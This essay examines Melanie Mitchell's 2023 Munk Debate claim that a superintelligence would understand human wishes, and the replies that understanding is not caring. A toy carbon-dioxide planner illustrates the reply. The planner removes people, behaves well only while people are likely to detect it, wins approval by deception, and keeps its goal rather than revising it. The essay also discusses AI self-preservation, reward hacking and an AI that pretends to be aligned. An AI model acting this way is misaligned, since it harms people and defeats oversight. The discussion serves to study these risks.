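# Knowing what humans want and wanting it: Melanie Mitchell's Munk Debate argument and the replies

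## What Mitchell argued at the Munk Debate

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series of public debates on large policy questions. On 22 June 2023, at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, of the Montreal AI institute Mila, as speaking for the motion, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, as speaking against it. Bengio and LeCun have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Mitchell works on AI and cognitive science and wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, took "existential" to mean either the end of human civilisation or a collapse so deep that civilisation never regains its course.

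Mitchell argued, among other things, that a machine smarter than people would have the common sense to understand what they ask of it, and so would not destroy them by misunderstanding an order. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and others replied that a machine can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. The dispute is about whether and how greater intelligence changes a machine's aims.

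Before the debate, 67% of the audience favoured the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. He does not know how many people answered. A reader later copied the official tally into the comments, 64% for and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that Mitchell and LeCun won by a swing of three points. Because the turnout is unknown, such a small shift is poor evidence even of which side was more persuasive.

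### The fear she was answering

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the fear with a thought experiment. People build an extremely capable machine to control the climate and tell it to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. The machine works out that people are the source of the excess and that the surest way to finish the job is to get rid of them. It then does so, following the order literally but producing a result that nobody who gave the order wanted.

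Russell's machine is a superintelligence, a machine much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It is also a failure of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The story is possible only if a machine can have both great ability and a ruinous aim. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal.

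The thesis is only about what is possible. One commenter under von Wendt's post thought it almost certainly true but very little evidence of danger, since engineers might find it fairly easy to give clever machines decent goals. The case for fearing Russell's machine depends on the thesis, but also on some reason to expect that the machine's goals will be wrong.

Mitchell's opponents thought they had such reasons. Griffiths interviewed all four speakers just before the debate, and The Hub, a Canadian outlet, published the interviews. Tegmark described a rogue AI that relentlessly pursues a goal at odds with human ones, and compared it to people who cut down a rainforest for money and wipe out species as a by-product. Bengio said it is very hard to ask a machine for what one intends, and that the resulting mismatch between instruction and intention could lead to acts that the machine perhaps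 "doesn't realize" are bad for people. He also said that almost any goal makes self-preservation useful, and that a machine trying to survive might need to control people, or to please or fool them.

Bengio described two different dangers. The first is a machine that does harm without realising it because it lacks some knowledge about people, and Mitchell's argument is an answer to this danger. The second is a machine that fools people, which it can only do if it knows them well. The loggers in Tegmark's comparison may also know what lives in the forest.

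### The argument in steps

In her opening statement Mitchell went through several ways in which AI might end humanity: a machine turns malevolent, a well-meaning machine misreads its orders, or a genocidal group uses AI as a weapon. Against the second she argued from common sense. Her example was a request to fix climate change, which is close to Russell's. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, has the argument running roughly as follows:

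1. A superintelligence is smarter than people in all respects. It would therefore have common sense, the everyday knowledge of how the world and people work.
2. Common sense includes grasping what a request means and why someone makes it. People who ask for a fix to climate change also want to avoid extinction, and anyone with common sense knows this.
3. Intelligence includes insight into one's own goals and into the likely effects of one's acts.
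4. A machine that killed everyone because it misread a request would lack the very things that make it a superintelligence. The idea of such a machine is a contradiction, and Mitchell calls belief in it the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence".
5. If a machine does lack this understanding, it makes no sense to give it unchecked autonomy and resources.

Von Wendt, who openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, summarizes Mitchell's argument in one entry of a table of the speakers' positions, which says that a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand what people really want. In this report, "the knowledge claim" refers to that conclusion.

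The first two steps of Mitchell's argument are hard to fault. Working out what people think and want is an intellectual task, and a machine that did it badly would not be much better than the best humans at nearly every such task. It would also be odd if a machine could outmanoeuvre every government on Earth but couldn't guess that people who want a stable climate also want to stay alive. Mitchell therefore has a good answer to the worry that a machine would take instructions too literally to know what its owner meant.

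But much of the answer follows from the definition of superintelligence, which doesn't determine which machines people will build. Someone might build a system that is far better than any human at biology, strategy and breaking into computers, but rather worse at understanding what a request means. Mitchell could fairly refuse to call it a superintelligence, but it could still do a great deal of damage.

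Her fifth step deals with that case and makes the whole argument a dilemma. Either the machine understands people and will not misread them, or it does not and nobody should put it in charge of anything important. The second half seems plainly right as advice but less certain as a forecast, and the speakers disagreed about the forecast. LeCun told The Hub that "people will not want" dangerous machines, so nobody has an incentive to build them unless they mean harm. Tegmark expected competition to override caution. He argued that companies with a human chief executive will lose to companies with an AI one, and that armies and governments face the same pressure. Griffiths raised a similar worry with Mitchell, that people would gradually hand their decisions to machines. She answered that she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough for that in the near future. That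 may be a reason not to worry yet, but it does not show that people would hold back if the machines were good enough to tempt them.

The other half of the dilemma also has a gap. The inference from "the machine understands the request" to "the machine will not kill us" requires the premise that the machine will use its understanding on behalf of whoever made the request. This premise is not among the five steps, and Byrnes challenges it directly in his reply.

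The gap also affects how to classify her position. Von Wendt's table lists Mitchell as a "No" on whether the orthogonality thesis is correct, though he notes that nobody used the term on stage. Her argument doesn't go that far. The thesis is about which goals a clever machine could have, while her claim is about what it would know, so a person can believe both. To reject the thesis, Mitchell needs a stronger claim, such as the one in her other work that general intelligence cannot exist apart from common sense, values and social judgment.

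### The same argument in 2021

Mitchell had already made the argument to Russell in February 2021, when they debated on the Munk Debates podcast in an episode called *The Rise of Thinking Machines*. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion was that the quest for "true AI" is among the great existential risks of our time.

An essay from the same year, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, describes the exchange. Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really mean when they give it incomplete instructions. If a general-purpose AI burned up all the energy in the universe doing a simple task someone had given it, she argued, it would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that powerful systems could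 plausibly pursue goals that are good or bad for people, which is the orthogonality thesis. He added that it seems very difficult to write down what people mean by "good" in a single objective fixed in advance.

Russell's example on the podcast was King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his family as a result. The Computing Community Consortium, an American computing body on whose council Mitchell sat, reports that he compared Midas's wish to a system with the fixed objective of maximizing clicks on a web page. Such a system gives no weight to anything else. An objective, in this sense, is whatever a system's choices serve, which may differ from what its makers had in mind. Mitchell described a slightly different situation, in which a machine receives an instruction and has to interpret it. In Russell's example, the makers have already built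 the objective in, and the mistake was theirs. The climate-control story fits either description, which is probably one reason the two sides talked past each other so easily.

The 2021 essay attributes the disagreement to different uses of the word "intelligent". On its reading, Russell meant the capacity to steer the future flexibly towards many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. If that is right, her conclusion follows from her definition, because a machine that must be friendly to count as intelligent cannot be an intelligent menace. That leaves open whether a powerful machine might be unfriendly, which the essay presents as the question worth debating.

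This seems half right. The two speakers did use the word differently, but the energy-burning machine in Mitchell's example fails because it lacks common sense, and common sense is at least partly knowledge. That part of her argument holds even with Russell's definition. A machine cannot have much control over the future in a world full of people unless it can predict what they will think, want and do. So a system that is superintelligent in Russell's sense would need much of the understanding Mitchell had in mind, however it used that understanding.

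### Her other reasons for rejecting the motion

Mitchell also gave other reasons for opposing the motion. These reasons and the argument from common sense don't depend on each other.

Mitchell thought superintelligence was a long way off. According to the Computing Community Consortium, she said on the 2021 podcast that seven decades of work had shown AI research to be "so much harder than we thought". At the debate she spoke of "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". *Munk Debate on AI*, a later commentary, quotes this phrase to support its view that her central point was how far off superintelligence is. Her reasoning rested partly on how people acquire common sense. They learn how the world works, she told The Hub, by having bodies and acting on things from infancy, and much of what they learn is never written down. She did not think language models, which learn passively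 from text, could have that kind of knowledge. In her view, then, the systems of 2023 had no obvious way to acquire the common sense that would keep a superintelligence from misreading what humans want.

Bengio did not claim to know when such machines would come, but he thought it might take a few years or decades. He said he would worry even if they were 20 years away, because the world has had a long time to act on climate change and has done little. The closer superintelligence is, the more Mitchell's case depends on the argument from common sense.

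Her second reason was that present systems have no desires. "They don't want anything," she said in the same interview. She thought that people project goals onto anything that talks, and that the press encourages them. Her example was a newspaper report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 had no access to the web, and that a person had typed everything in and suggested using a hired worker. Her correction of the story is fair, but it is a weaker reason to reject the motion, which was about AI research and development and so included systems not yet built.

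She also argued that society is hard to destroy, because its institutions and technologies form layers of complexity that protect people against sudden shocks. Anyone who wanted to use AI to kill everybody would have to get through all of these layers. She said this kind of bad actor was the only plausible scenario her opponents might raise, but she doubted that AI would give such a person a new and uniquely powerful means. She expected real harm from disinformation, bias and economic disruption, but not on an existential scale.

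Finally, Mitchell said that claims of extinction lack evidence, draw attention away from present harms, and put AI's benefits at risk. Von Wendt found this dismissive, given what he counted as two decades of alignment research. A commenter under his post replied that Mitchell and LeCun had made the best points of the evening.

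## The reply that understanding is not caring

On 27 June 2023, five days after the debate, Steven Byrnes published a blog post on how the two sides had talked past each other. He agreed with Bengio and Tegmark about the motion, and listed what he would try to convince each of their opponents of. One of the four items for Mitchell concerns the premise missing from her argument, that the machine would use its understanding on people's behalf.

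Byrnes wrote that common sense has an "is" part (mice are smaller than elephants) and an "ought" part (it is bad to murder your friend and take his things). He regrets that English has one phrase for both, because a mind can have the first without the second. His evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who are good at the "is" part and aware of the "ought" part but not motivated by it. He thinks the same can be true of an AI, and expects it to be true "without specific effort and new technical ideas".

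The terms "is" and "ought" slightly blur Byrnes's point, which is that knowing a norm differs from being moved by it. A sociopath knows that other people condemn murder, and this is a fact about people. Byrnes can grant Mitchell that a superintelligence would know what people want and what they would think monstrous. He denies only that this knowledge would be enough to make it spare them.

His other three proposals answer her other reasons for rejecting the motion. The first is that nobody should be 99% confident that AI is more than 30 years away from some achievement, or that it is less than 30 years away. The second is that 30 years is part of the foreseeable future, since people routinely discuss the climate in 2053 and beyond. The third is that a risk can be real without a validated mathematical model, as it would be if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships drawing closer each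 year.

### What her opponents said at the time

According to Video Highlight's summary, one debater gave part of this answer on stage, arguing that intelligence is a tool for good or ill, that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse, and that it is naive to assume a smarter AI will care about humans. The speaker also mentioned the mammoths, presumably because human intelligence did not help them. The summary does not name the speaker, but it was probably Tegmark, since a later reply about Hitler is addressed to him and he had already made a comparison with species that people wiped out.

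The remark seems to have been aimed at LeCun, whose view von Wendt's table lists as "intelligence is generally beneficial". Mitchell had made a different claim, that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret people's goals. A commenter under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought her opponents had missed a chance to reply that such an AI would understand the goals but just not care about them.

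Bengio made this reply in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* on 24 June 2023, two days after the debate. He has an imaginary sceptic argue that a superhuman AI told not to harm humanity would understand people's needs and values, so alignment is "a non-problem". Bengio answers that even if such an AI understands what people want, "this doesn't mean that it will do what we want it to do". But in his next sentence he calls it a fundamental issue that AI systems may fail to understand human intentions and values, which is a different worry and the one Mitchell's argument answers.

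His examples fit the first worry better. He writes that corporations find loopholes in the law all the time, and that fossil fuel companies deceived the public for decades in pursuit of profit. A company that pays lawyers to find a loophole usually knows roughly what the legislators intended.

### Earlier versions of the dispute

The dispute and the phrase "dumb superintelligence" both predate the debate by about a decade. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, used the phrase to criticize a well-known thought experiment in which programmers tell a machine to make humans happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip, even though every human objects. Loosemore complained that the story assumes a machine intelligent enough to outwit all of humanity but unable to recognize that people who object to the plan are not happy about it.

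He distinguished this from a cruder argument, that a machine too dumb to understand an order to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous. His own objection was that it is inconsistent to assume a machine that reasons so badly about happiness will reason flawlessly when people try to switch it off. He thought that anyone who believed both had to explain how one system could do both.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, sees the same story. In his view, the machine would listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs, so it would know that its programmers now regarded the goal as a mistake. But it "just won't care", because nobody programmed it to want what they wanted.

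This seems enough to answer the charge of inconsistency. The machine need not believe that the drip makes people happy in the ordinary sense. It has a formula that its makers labelled "happiness", the drip scores well on that formula, and the machine has no false beliefs about either. Loosemore could still ask whether competent engineers would ever build a machine whose aim is a fixed formula that its own understanding cannot revise. That is a good engineering question, but asking it means giving up the claim that the machine is a contradiction.

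In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, summed up the reply in the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." He began with a mock proof that superintelligence is safe. If a wish turns out badly, the genie must have been too stupid to understand it, too weak to grant it, or hateful. A superintelligence is neither stupid nor weak, and nobody would build a hateful one, so all wishes turn out well. The proof leaves out the possibility that the genie understands the wish but has other aims. This argument shows only that the genie might not care, so the slogan slightly overstates it.

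Nick Bostrom made the point more precisely in *Superintelligence* (2014). His example is an AI whose final goal is to make people happy and which does so by putting electrodes in their brains. He wrote that the AI may well understand that its programmers did not mean this, but that it will care about what they meant only instrumentally. For instance, knowing what they meant could help it act as they hope until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

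### A planner that knows what people meant

A small example with invented numbers shows how these pieces fit together. A planner has the job of returning carbon dioxide to 280 parts per million (ppm), about the preindustrial level. For every plan it predicts the final concentration, c, and the chance, p, that the plan is what people meant. It then gives the plan a score,

score = −|c − 280|,

and carries out the plan with the highest score. Plan A replaces fossil fuels. It ends at 300 ppm and has a 0.95 chance of being what people meant. Plan B removes the people. It ends at 281 ppm and has no chance of being what they meant. The planner predicts both chances correctly. Plan A scores −20 and plan B scores −1, so the planner picks B.

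The planner predicts people's wishes correctly. If asked whether people would want plan B, it could truthfully answer no. A better world model, the part of the system that makes the predictions, would not change the choice, because p is not part of the score.

The choice changes if the designers put p into the score with some weight, w:

score = −|c − 280| + w × p.

Plan A now scores −20 + 0.95w and plan B still scores −1, so plan A scores higher when 0.95w is more than 19, which means w is more than 20.

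| Plan | Final level | Chance it is what people meant | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 10 | Score, w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: replace fossil fuels | 300 ppm | 0.95 | −20 | −10.5 | 8.5 |
| B: remove the people | 281 ppm | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With w at 10, the planner gives some weight to what people meant and still removes them, so a little caring may not be enough. How much is enough depends on the plans available. Suppose there is also a plan C, which ends at 281 ppm too and has a 0.90 chance of being what people meant. It beats plan A for any w below 380, so a planner with w at 30 would accept the extra risk of doing something nobody wanted in order to get 19 ppm closer to the target.

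The example also shows what Bostrom meant by "only instrumentally". Say w is zero again, but people might discover plan B and stop it, which would leave the concentration at 420 ppm. The planner chooses the plan with the higher average score. If the chance of discovery is 50%, plan B averages −70.5, so the planner picks plan A. A caring planner would do the same, but this one does it only because people might stop plan B. If the chance of discovery falls below about 14%, it returns to plan B without any change in its aims.

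This is a difficulty for LeCun's view that engineers can make AI safe step by step. According to Video Highlight, he argued on stage that they would start with systems about as smart as a mouse, check that these behave, and only then make them smarter. Such checks would catch many faults, but they would be worse at catching a system that behaves well because it expects people to notice if it doesn't.

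### Why not tell it to do what we mean?

When p is missing from the score, telling the machine to do what people mean has an effect only if the score already gives weight to instructions. Otherwise, the instruction is just one more thing for the world model to interpret. The original planner would understand "do what we mean" perfectly well but would still choose plans by their distance from 280 ppm.

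A commenter under *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* thought that Mitchell had conflated two abilities. When people make requests after training, a capable AI could probably distinguish what they say from what they mean. But Mitchell seemed to assume that it would also check its own trained aims for similar gaps and fix them. The commenter wrote that an AI might work that way, but nothing guarantees it. People sometimes discover that they want something other than what their parents wanted them to want, and they keep their own desire.

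So the designers have to build the weight in, and Bensinger thought they had to do it before the superintelligence exists, while they and the early machine still understand human values poorly. The superintelligence may eventually understand those values better than people do, but its makers can't ask it how they should have written its first version. If they get it wrong, the finished machine will be able to see the mistake but won't want to correct it.

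This argument is somewhat dated. Bensinger pictured programmers coding a goal into a machine that did not yet understand much. A language model first learns a great deal about what people mean, and its developers then use its own judgements of good and bad answers to help train its behaviour. They can therefore use a machine's understanding before it is superintelligent, but they still have to make sure that the training produces the aim they intended, not one that merely resembles it.

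The resemblance matters because nobody can observe the true value of p directly. Engineers can record what people say about a plan, and they may be tempted to put that in the score. A plan D could end at 281 ppm, do something people would hate, and deceive them so thoroughly that they all report approval. If plan A gets 95% approval and w is 30, plan A scores 8.5 and plan D scores 29. Putting more weight on approval makes this worse, because plan D's lead is 19 + 0.05w.

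Punishing complaints is no better, because plan B leaves nobody to complain. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a similar failure. Its wish-granting device, the Outcome Pump, has a regret button and avoids any future in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam crushes him before he can press it, so the device has met its requirement exactly.

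Bengio sees a mild form of the same problem in the training of language models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what it does, makes the models try to please and convince the people who grade their answers, which is not the same as telling them the truth. He connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure tends to stop being good when someone optimizes for it. He does not conclude that every powerful AI must be unsafe, and is fairly confident that people could build a superhuman "oracle" that would answer questions and have no goals of its own. But he worries that someone could easily write a program around the oracle that uses its understanding to pursue a goal the programmer chose.

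### Possible and likely

A single case of understanding without caring is enough to refute the claim that understanding guarantees caring. The planner is such a case in principle, and the sociopath seems to be one in practice. Mitchell might object that a planner with a two-line score is too simple to count as intelligent, but she would then need to show that caring has to appear as such a system becomes more capable. Her argument at the debate gives no reason to think it does.

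Neither case shows that uncaring AI is likely. People often argue that it is likely, because very few of the goals a clever machine could have include human welfare. This argument would work if engineers picked goals at random, but they don't, and a company that sells an assistant has good commercial reasons to want it to treat customers well.

Bensinger's better argument was that developers have more reason to pursue intelligence than concern for people, because intelligence helps with almost any goal and concern for people helps with very few. Intelligence is also easier to train, because a system can quickly correct bad predictions by checking them against the world, while nobody has an equally dependable way to correct its ethical judgements. Stuart Russell adds that when an objective leaves out something people care about, a system that pursues the objective hard will often push that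 thing to an extreme. Plan B is an example. Bengio thinks a gap in power makes small errors of this kind more serious, much as a rich corporation can do more with a loophole than a poor one.

These arguments give some reason to expect trouble from a system that pursues a fixed objective with great skill. They don't show how hard it would be to find a good objective, which is where Byrnes and LeCun disagree most directly. LeCun's answer at the debate was "objective-driven" AI, whose makers would control it with objectives and safety constraints and could build in emotions such as empathy. He had already described such a design in a 2022 paper. Much like the planner from the example, it has a world model that predicts the results of actions and a cost module that rates how bad they are, and it looks for actions with a low cost.

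Byrnes had criticized that paper shortly before the debate for covering the hard part in only a sentence or two, with the suggestion that designers choose a cost that makes the machine kind and obedient. He argued that nobody knows how to write such a cost, and that a machine built without one would pursue its own interests "with callous disregard for humanity". He thought this was the biggest reason he and LeCun disagreed about the danger.

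In posts from 2025 and 2026, Byrnes similarly argued that reinforcement learning in general would, by default, lead to powerful AI that behaves like a ruthless sociopath. One reason he gave is that human kindness depends on innate drives, which make most people feel something when others suffer or are pleased with them, even when they gain nothing by it. A machine will not get such drives just by becoming good at its tasks, and neuroscientists do not yet understand them well enough for anyone to copy them. His other reason is that when rewards depend only on what a system visibly does, honest conduct and undetected cheating earn the same reward, so a system whose trainers wanted it to learn not to cheat may instead learn not to get caught.

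Byrnes accepts that language models mostly do not behave like sociopaths, which he attributes to their imitation of human writing. But he expects the most powerful systems to rely more on reinforcement learning and planning, and less on imitation. His case that uncaring AI is likely therefore depends on a forecast about how people will build it, and on the claim that nobody will have worked out by then how to design rewards that make an AI kind. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the difference between knowing and caring. When a reader of his 2023 post asked how large he thought the danger was, Byrnes said that, if forced to pick a number, he would put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next 30 years at more than 50%, and added that this was just his opinion.

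## Whether intelligence can be separated from values

Byrnes's reply depends on the idea that a machine could understand what humans want without wanting it itself. Mitchell had rejected this idea in 2019, in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, an essay for the New York Times that the Salt Lake Tribune reprinted. She wrote that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated. She expected the same of any machine with general intelligence. She thought its objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it took part in human society, rather than simply being inserted by its makers. It would pursue them with the common sense, values and social judgment "without which general intelligence cannot exist".

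This integration claim would fill the gap in her debate argument. The planner in the carbon dioxide example knows that nobody wants plan B but picks it anyway. If Mitchell is right, a system that single-minded could not understand people well enough to carry out plan B.

Mitchell believed that emotions and "irrational" biases may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, though she wrote, "I can't prove it." She cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Human neurons do elaborate calculations all the time, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell thought people were too quick to imagine a machine with a human's flexibility and a computer's speed and precision.

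Her evidence comes from human psychology. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she cites research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body. The brain systems people use to think are extensively linked to those they use to sense and move, and many abstract concepts seem to rest on physical ones. She concludes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports a "pure rationality" separable from emotion and culture. However, she stops short of saying that these attributes can't be separated. She writes that it is "not at all clear" that they can, and lists the question as open. In her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she similarly limits her claim, writing that intelligence is deeply connected with goals and values "in humans, at least". She thought it much more likely than not that a machine's goals would have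 to come from its own social and cultural upbringing.

Human psychology seems a weak basis for a claim about all possible minds. Mitchell's 2021 paper gives a reason for caution, since it describes how differently abilities cluster in machines. Chess and hard mathematics were relatively easy for computers, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old were very difficult. Anyone who knew only people would have expected a chess champion to be able to recognise a cup. Mitchell could reply that chess programs are narrow and that general intelligence is different. That may be true, but it needs support from an argument about general intelligence itself, beyond the human case.

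The integration claim may offer only limited reassurance about safety. If nobody can insert a machine's goals, its makers have less control over them, and the upbringing that forms them can go badly. People with plenty of common sense and social judgment have organised wars. For a machine to be safe, its values would have to be decent and extend to humans in general, which doesn't follow from the integration claim.

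### One word in two premises

Two philosophers, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, developed a related objection more carefully. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

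Müller and Cannon examine the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They think both of its premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If they are right, the argument is invalid because it equivocates.

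They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second would need new support, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could later change their mind, and presumably a superintelligence could too.

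Suppose instead that both are about instrumental intelligence. Programs already play the board game Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to notice that its power supply and its opponent's weaknesses also affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who must keep working out which goals matter now and may give up a battle to win the war. A dangerous machine would have to resemble the general. They ask why a machine able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" would be unable to think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

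This argument is better than an appeal to human psychology because it offers a reason why broad competence might come with reflection on goals. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could not think of any mental ability, including the ability to reason about ethics, that would not serve some goal. A superintelligent Go player could therefore consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list.

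Whether a machine that only cares about Go would accept the thought that killing all humans has negative utility depends on what "negative utility" means. If the phrase means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe it, just as it is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the phrase means more suffering and less pleasure in the world, the machine can agree that the thought is true and carry on, since it doesn't care about either.

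### Must a machine that reflects change its mind?

Müller and Cannon point out that the usual mathematical models of an ideal agent leave no room for revising goals, so the stability of goals in those models proves little. Under its original score, the carbon dioxide planner prefers plan B, removing the people (−1), to plan A, replacing fossil fuels (−20). Suppose the planner can now rewrite that score and considers giving a weight of 30 to the chance that a plan is what people meant.

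The planner predicts that with the new score it would choose plan A and finish at 300 ppm. It can judge that outcome only by its present score, which rates the change at −20. Keeping the present score leads to plan B and a rating of −1, so the planner keeps it. It keeps its goal because it correctly understands what the change would lead to.

Häggström describes this mechanism with a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. He allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises it a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would then switch. The planner would also switch if people could read its score and would stop it at 420 ppm unless it changed the score. Keeping the old score would then be worth −140 and changing it −20. Such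 a planner would end up caring what people meant, but because of the inspection rather than moral insight.

So a system that can reflect on its goals doesn't have to revise them. But the example assumes that the machine judges everything by one fixed standard, including proposals to change that standard. Häggström admits to a bit of circularity here. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason had never really had paperclips as its final goal. That answer presupposes that machines can have such stable final goals, which is part of what he wants to show.

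People may not have any final goal in this sense, which could explain why reflection changes them. A machine with many loosely connected aims might change as it reflected too, though not necessarily for the better. Cannon posted the paper online for criticism, and one commenter under *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Neither would ever have to change sides, because their loyalties came from history, not logic. Another commenter noted that reflection might come too late. A machine busy with Go could destroy all life and then spend 30 million years proving theorems about the game before concluding that Go doesn't matter.

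Häggström thinks intelligence would guarantee good behaviour only if three things were true: there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Even if all three were true, they might not protect humans, since the true morality could favour replacing people with something happier.

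Müller and Cannon observe that Kant accepted something like the third condition, while Hume did not. They say that anyone who assumes a superintelligence would lack moral motivation needs to argue for that assumption. This seems right if the claim is that it would certainly lack such motivation, but a claim of risk requires only a reasonable chance that it would. Müller and Cannon also grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, though they don't count this as superintelligence.

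### What remains without the word "intelligence"

*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an essay by Alex Flint, traced the 2021 dispute to two meanings of "intelligent", power over the future and friendliness. Flint saw some sense in both uses but recommended dropping the word. He might not naturally call a corporation intelligent if it pursued a rigid, short-sighted goal very effectively, though he considered such a corporation powerful. He would happily use the word for the way a dog or a horse responds to a person, although neither animal steers the future very much.

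Without the word "intelligence", nobody has to decide whether a machine that kills everyone should be called superintelligent, or which sense of the word belongs in each premise. The remaining question is whether the process that makes a machine able to steer the future, even against human opposition, would also give it friendly aims.

The planner shows that separating intelligence from values involves no contradiction, but it doesn't show that the separation is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI defend only the possibility of clever machines with bad goals, then argue as if they had shown more. Mitchell's side has the opposite problem, because her phrase "cannot exist" is about what is possible, while her evidence suggests at most that intelligence and values tend to develop together in creatures that grow up as people do. The integration claim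 is much more plausible as a forecast of how people will actually build general intelligence.

### Values as a filter

Heylighen (2026) defends something close to the stronger version in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that any intelligence without built-in values would run into the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, chess has 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more options than chess.

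Animals cope because evolution has given them preferences that rule out most options in advance. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. In Heylighen's view, language models cope because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and this depends partly on the writers' values. A model designing a paperclip factory will therefore never suggest people as a raw material. A machine that judged every step only by the number of paperclips would lose these filters. It would never finish considering possible obstacles, such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and the side effects of every remedy.

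But a filter need not contain any human values. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, so the chess numbers can't show that a machine with one goal must be overwhelmed by possibilities. It learned to estimate which positions tend to lead to a win and ignores most of the others. These estimates are values in Heylighen's broad sense of systematic preferences, but they are only about chess. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn which steps tend to lead to paperclips. It could also be dangerous without removing every obstacle, just as a company can put its rivals out of business without foreseeing every sunspot.

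Heylighen could answer that chess has fixed rules and quick, clear results, whereas a machine in the open world has to learn what is relevant, and human writing is the best source available. This is a reasonable point about how developers build AI now. But a machine could learn what people find relevant without adopting their sense of right and wrong. A swindler, for example, has to know very well what his victims will notice and care about.

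His paper ends by conceding that if AI agents were selected for their ability to grow and copy themselves independently, they could evolve values that conflict with human ones, and might compete with people for electricity. This narrows his claim a good deal. On his account, intelligence always comes with some values, but which ones depends on the process that shaped it, and they suit people when that process rewards usefulness to people.

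### People who know and do not care

Byrnes supported his reply with the example of high-functioning sociopaths. Most of the relevant research is on psychopathy, a closely related condition that involves shallow emotions, little remorse and impulsive, antisocial conduct. Many psychologists used to think that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong, partly because in earlier studies they often failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. For example, they tended to say that hitting a waiter and wearing pyjamas to a restaurant were equally forbidden.

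*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas, most of them about harming one person to save others, and said whether he would do it. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they said yes, and all three were more willing to cause harm at a distance, for instance by flipping a switch, than by direct physical contact. The psychopaths' emotional response was unusual, though. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths.

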